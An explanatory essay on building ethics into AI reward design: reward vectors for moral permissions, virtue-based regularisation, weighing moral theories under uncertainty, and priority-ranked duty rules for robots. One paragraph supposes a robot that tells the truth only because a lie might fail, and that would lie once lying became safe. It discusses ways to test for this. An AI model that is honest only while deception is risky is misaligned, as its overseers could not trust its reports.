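Many people think morality allows a choice even when one option is better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin does more good, but you may also give it away. Maximizing a single score permits both acts only if they tie exactly, and the tie would disappear if your headache got slightly worse.

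The encyclopedia's solution is to use two rankings. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. One theory it describes ranks outcomes by other people's well-being, and separately by everyone's well-being with the agent's own counted ten times. Suppose relieving the severe headache is worth 5 and relieving the mild one is worth 1.

| Act | Others' well-being | Everyone's, with the agent's counted ten times |
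|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 0 | 50 |
| Give it to the stranger | 1 | 1 |

Neither act beats the other on both rankings, so both are permissible. The two rankings form a reward vector with two entries, and the permissible acts are those that no alternative beats on both. A vector can therefore represent permissions that a single score cannot. The encyclopedia concedes that the number ten seems arbitrary.

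These permissions exist because people have their own lives to look after, and it is hard to claim the same of a robot. A care robot, for example, would have no apparent reason to keep the aspirin for itself. Permissions matter more when the robot advises people, since a robot that ranked every option on one scale would tell a nurse that she had to give up every free evening that someone else could put to better use.

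Another kind of permission lets people settle for a good enough result. Brown's example is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative:

| Option | Well-being | When the best alternative scores 120 | When the best alternative scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Right | Right |
| B | 80 | Wrong | Right |

In the last column, A and B are both right, so a fixed ranking of outcomes would have to rank them equally. When a better option raises the threshold to 96, only A is right, so the ranking would have to put A above B. No fixed ranking can do both. A designer can avoid this by making the reward depend on which other options are available, giving 1 to any option that is good enough and 0 to the rest. But the designer then has to know the best achievable result before training the agent.

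### Dispositions instead of totals

Virtue ethics concerns an agent's character. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) represents utilitarianism as a reward function, duties as inviolable constraints, and virtues as *policy priors*, meaning tendencies that shape what the agent learns. On this account, the three theories belong in different parts of a learning system rather than in three entries of one reward vector.

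Ghasemi and Crowley also see virtues as stable habits of a whole policy. They describe a method from earlier research called affinity-based reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes down how often a virtuous agent would choose each action, and the learning agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $L$ is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the virtuous ones, and λ is the weight on $L$. Suppose the virtuous pattern is to tell the truth 90% of the time, and lying earns 1 extra point. The agent then tells the truth 40% of the time when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 5, and 89% when λ is 50.

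Adding an entry to the reward vector and taking a weighted sum would not produce this gradual change. If each truthful answer earned a fixed bonus, the agent would always lie when the bonus was below 1 and never lie when it was above 1. Ghasemi and Crowley report that in a simple role-playing game, the agent's behaviour moved towards the virtuous pattern as λ grew. They note that the game had only one agent, and that writing down a virtuous pattern for a complex task would be difficult.

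But telling the truth nine times in ten is a crude picture of honesty. An honest person's occasional lies are not random, and the method scores only how often the agent lies, not why. Any reward that depends only on states and actions has trouble accounting for the reasons behind an act. One robot might tell the truth because it can't predict whether a lie would succeed, and another because it has learned not to mislead people, yet they would collect identical rewards until lying became safe. Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing an agent's incentives to see whether its conduct lasts. This would help tell such robots apart, although it measures how stable their habits are, not their motives.

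They also sketch a system that combines theories. A filter removes forbidden actions, and a router then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian policy according to the context. The disagreement between theories then becomes a disagreement about how the router should choose. A committed utilitarian would want it to choose the utilitarian policy every time, and would also object to the filter.

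### Comparing the stakes between theories

A designer who cannot represent a theory through shared entries can give each theory its own entry, containing its overall score for each act, and weight the entries by credence in each theory. This can represent the dispute over physiotherapy, since the utilitarian and the Rawlsian would score the three options separately. But the designer then needs to know how a point under one theory compares with a point under another.

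Some theories rank options without scoring them. A code of duties might only rank telling the truth above silence, and silence above lying. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If the robot must choose between silence and a statement that is equally likely to be true or false, the two options tie under the first set of scores, but under the second the statement has an expected score of 5 and silence has 1. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore restrict themselves to theories that specify how much better one option is than another.

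Such theories still lack a shared unit. Ecoffet and Lehman compare measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", which would give the second theory far too much weight. In their trolley problem with five people on the track, the scores for doing nothing, diverting and pushing were −5, −2 and −1 under utilitarianism and 0, −1 and −4 under deontology. Multiplying a theory's scores by a constant changes nothing that the theory recommends by itself, but at equal credence it changes the choice:

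| Deontological scores | Do nothing | Divert | Push | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Divert |
| Multiplied by 10 | −2.5 | −6 | −20.5 | Do nothing |
| Divided by 10 | −2.5 | −1.05 | −0.7 | Push |

A designer could therefore get any of the three acts without changing either theory or the credences. Theories that share a unit don't have this problem. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter can still measure human pain the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest combining such theories before dealing with the rest.

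One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their typical distance from it, before applying the credences. In the trolley case, the two theories' original scores happen to vary equally, so all three rows of the table lead to diverting the trolley. The agent makes the same choice for any credence in the deontological theory between 25% and 75%.

Rescaling each decision separately would hide how much is at stake. With two options, the difference between their values would be exactly 2 under every theory, whether the choice concerns one life or a thousand. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore average the variation over all the states the agent meets.

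Their method can still be affected by an option that both theories rank last. They added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, compared with −1 under both for diverting the trolley onto one person. The agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. For example, suppose there are five people on the track and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. Without doomsday, the agent diverts. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 2 to 140, but that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to 4.5. The four-life difference between diverting and doing nothing then counts for very little, and the agent would divert only if its credence in utilitarianism were above about 0.89.

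The doomsday action did not affect their other method, the budget of votes. But under that method, the number of people on the track in the basic trolley problem made no difference to which theory won. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown, the agent took some account of the stakes, because saving votes for a more serious case was worthwhile.

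The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these trade-offs are unavoidable. Any voting method without randomness that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must give one voter all the power. Rescaling respects unanimous preferences but is affected by irrelevant options, while Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that the budget method ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimous preferences. They also suggest that a common scale might be hard but not impossible to find, and that researchers could infer one from people's judgments about particular cases. The scale would then depend on whom the researchers asked.

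### Keeping theories out of the reward

Kolker and colleagues avoid a common unit by representing each theory with its own kind of information. Their planner uses numbers for utilitarianism and broken or unbroken duties for deontology. The people who approve the system rank the theories by priority, with ties allowed.

One test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If each death scores −10, stealing at once has an expected score of −5. Waiting gives Hal a 16% chance of surviving, for an expected score of −8.4. A planner steals the insulin if it ranks utilitarianism first and waits if it ranks respect for Carla's property first.

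For theories with the same priority, the planner evaluates the decision in hindsight from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against an act if it violates a theory, another act could have avoided the violation, and the chosen act made it more likely. The planner picks the act with the smallest chance of such an outcome. For example, a company that could develop a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives is open to criticism if it develops a beauty product instead, but not if it develops the drug and the research fails. The method needs no exchange rate between theories, but someone still has to set the order of priority.

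Dargasz goes further and leaves out moral theories. The delivery robot on the bridge has rules that link facts to obligations: if someone is in the water, rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off. The rules are ranked by priority for cases where the robot can't follow both. One component blocks moves that would push somebody into the water, and another steers the robot through a rescue. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the missing rule.

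People who disagree about theories can often agree on rules like these. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both tell the robot to rescue someone who is drowning, and the robot can cite that rule to explain its action. In initial experiments, with a program acting as the judge, the robot learned and followed the rules. But a fixed order of priorities is open to the same objection about context as any other fixed ranking. Dargasz also discusses the criticism that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A robot that always puts rescue first would rush across the bridge whether the risk of knocking someone off was 1% or 90%. Dargasz considers using expected outcomes to set the priorities in future work, which would reintroduce numerical values.

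The judge must also give consistent corrections. If half of the stakeholders would push a person off the bridge to save two who are drowning, and the other half would never do so, their corrections contradict each other, and the designer again needs a rule for combining them.
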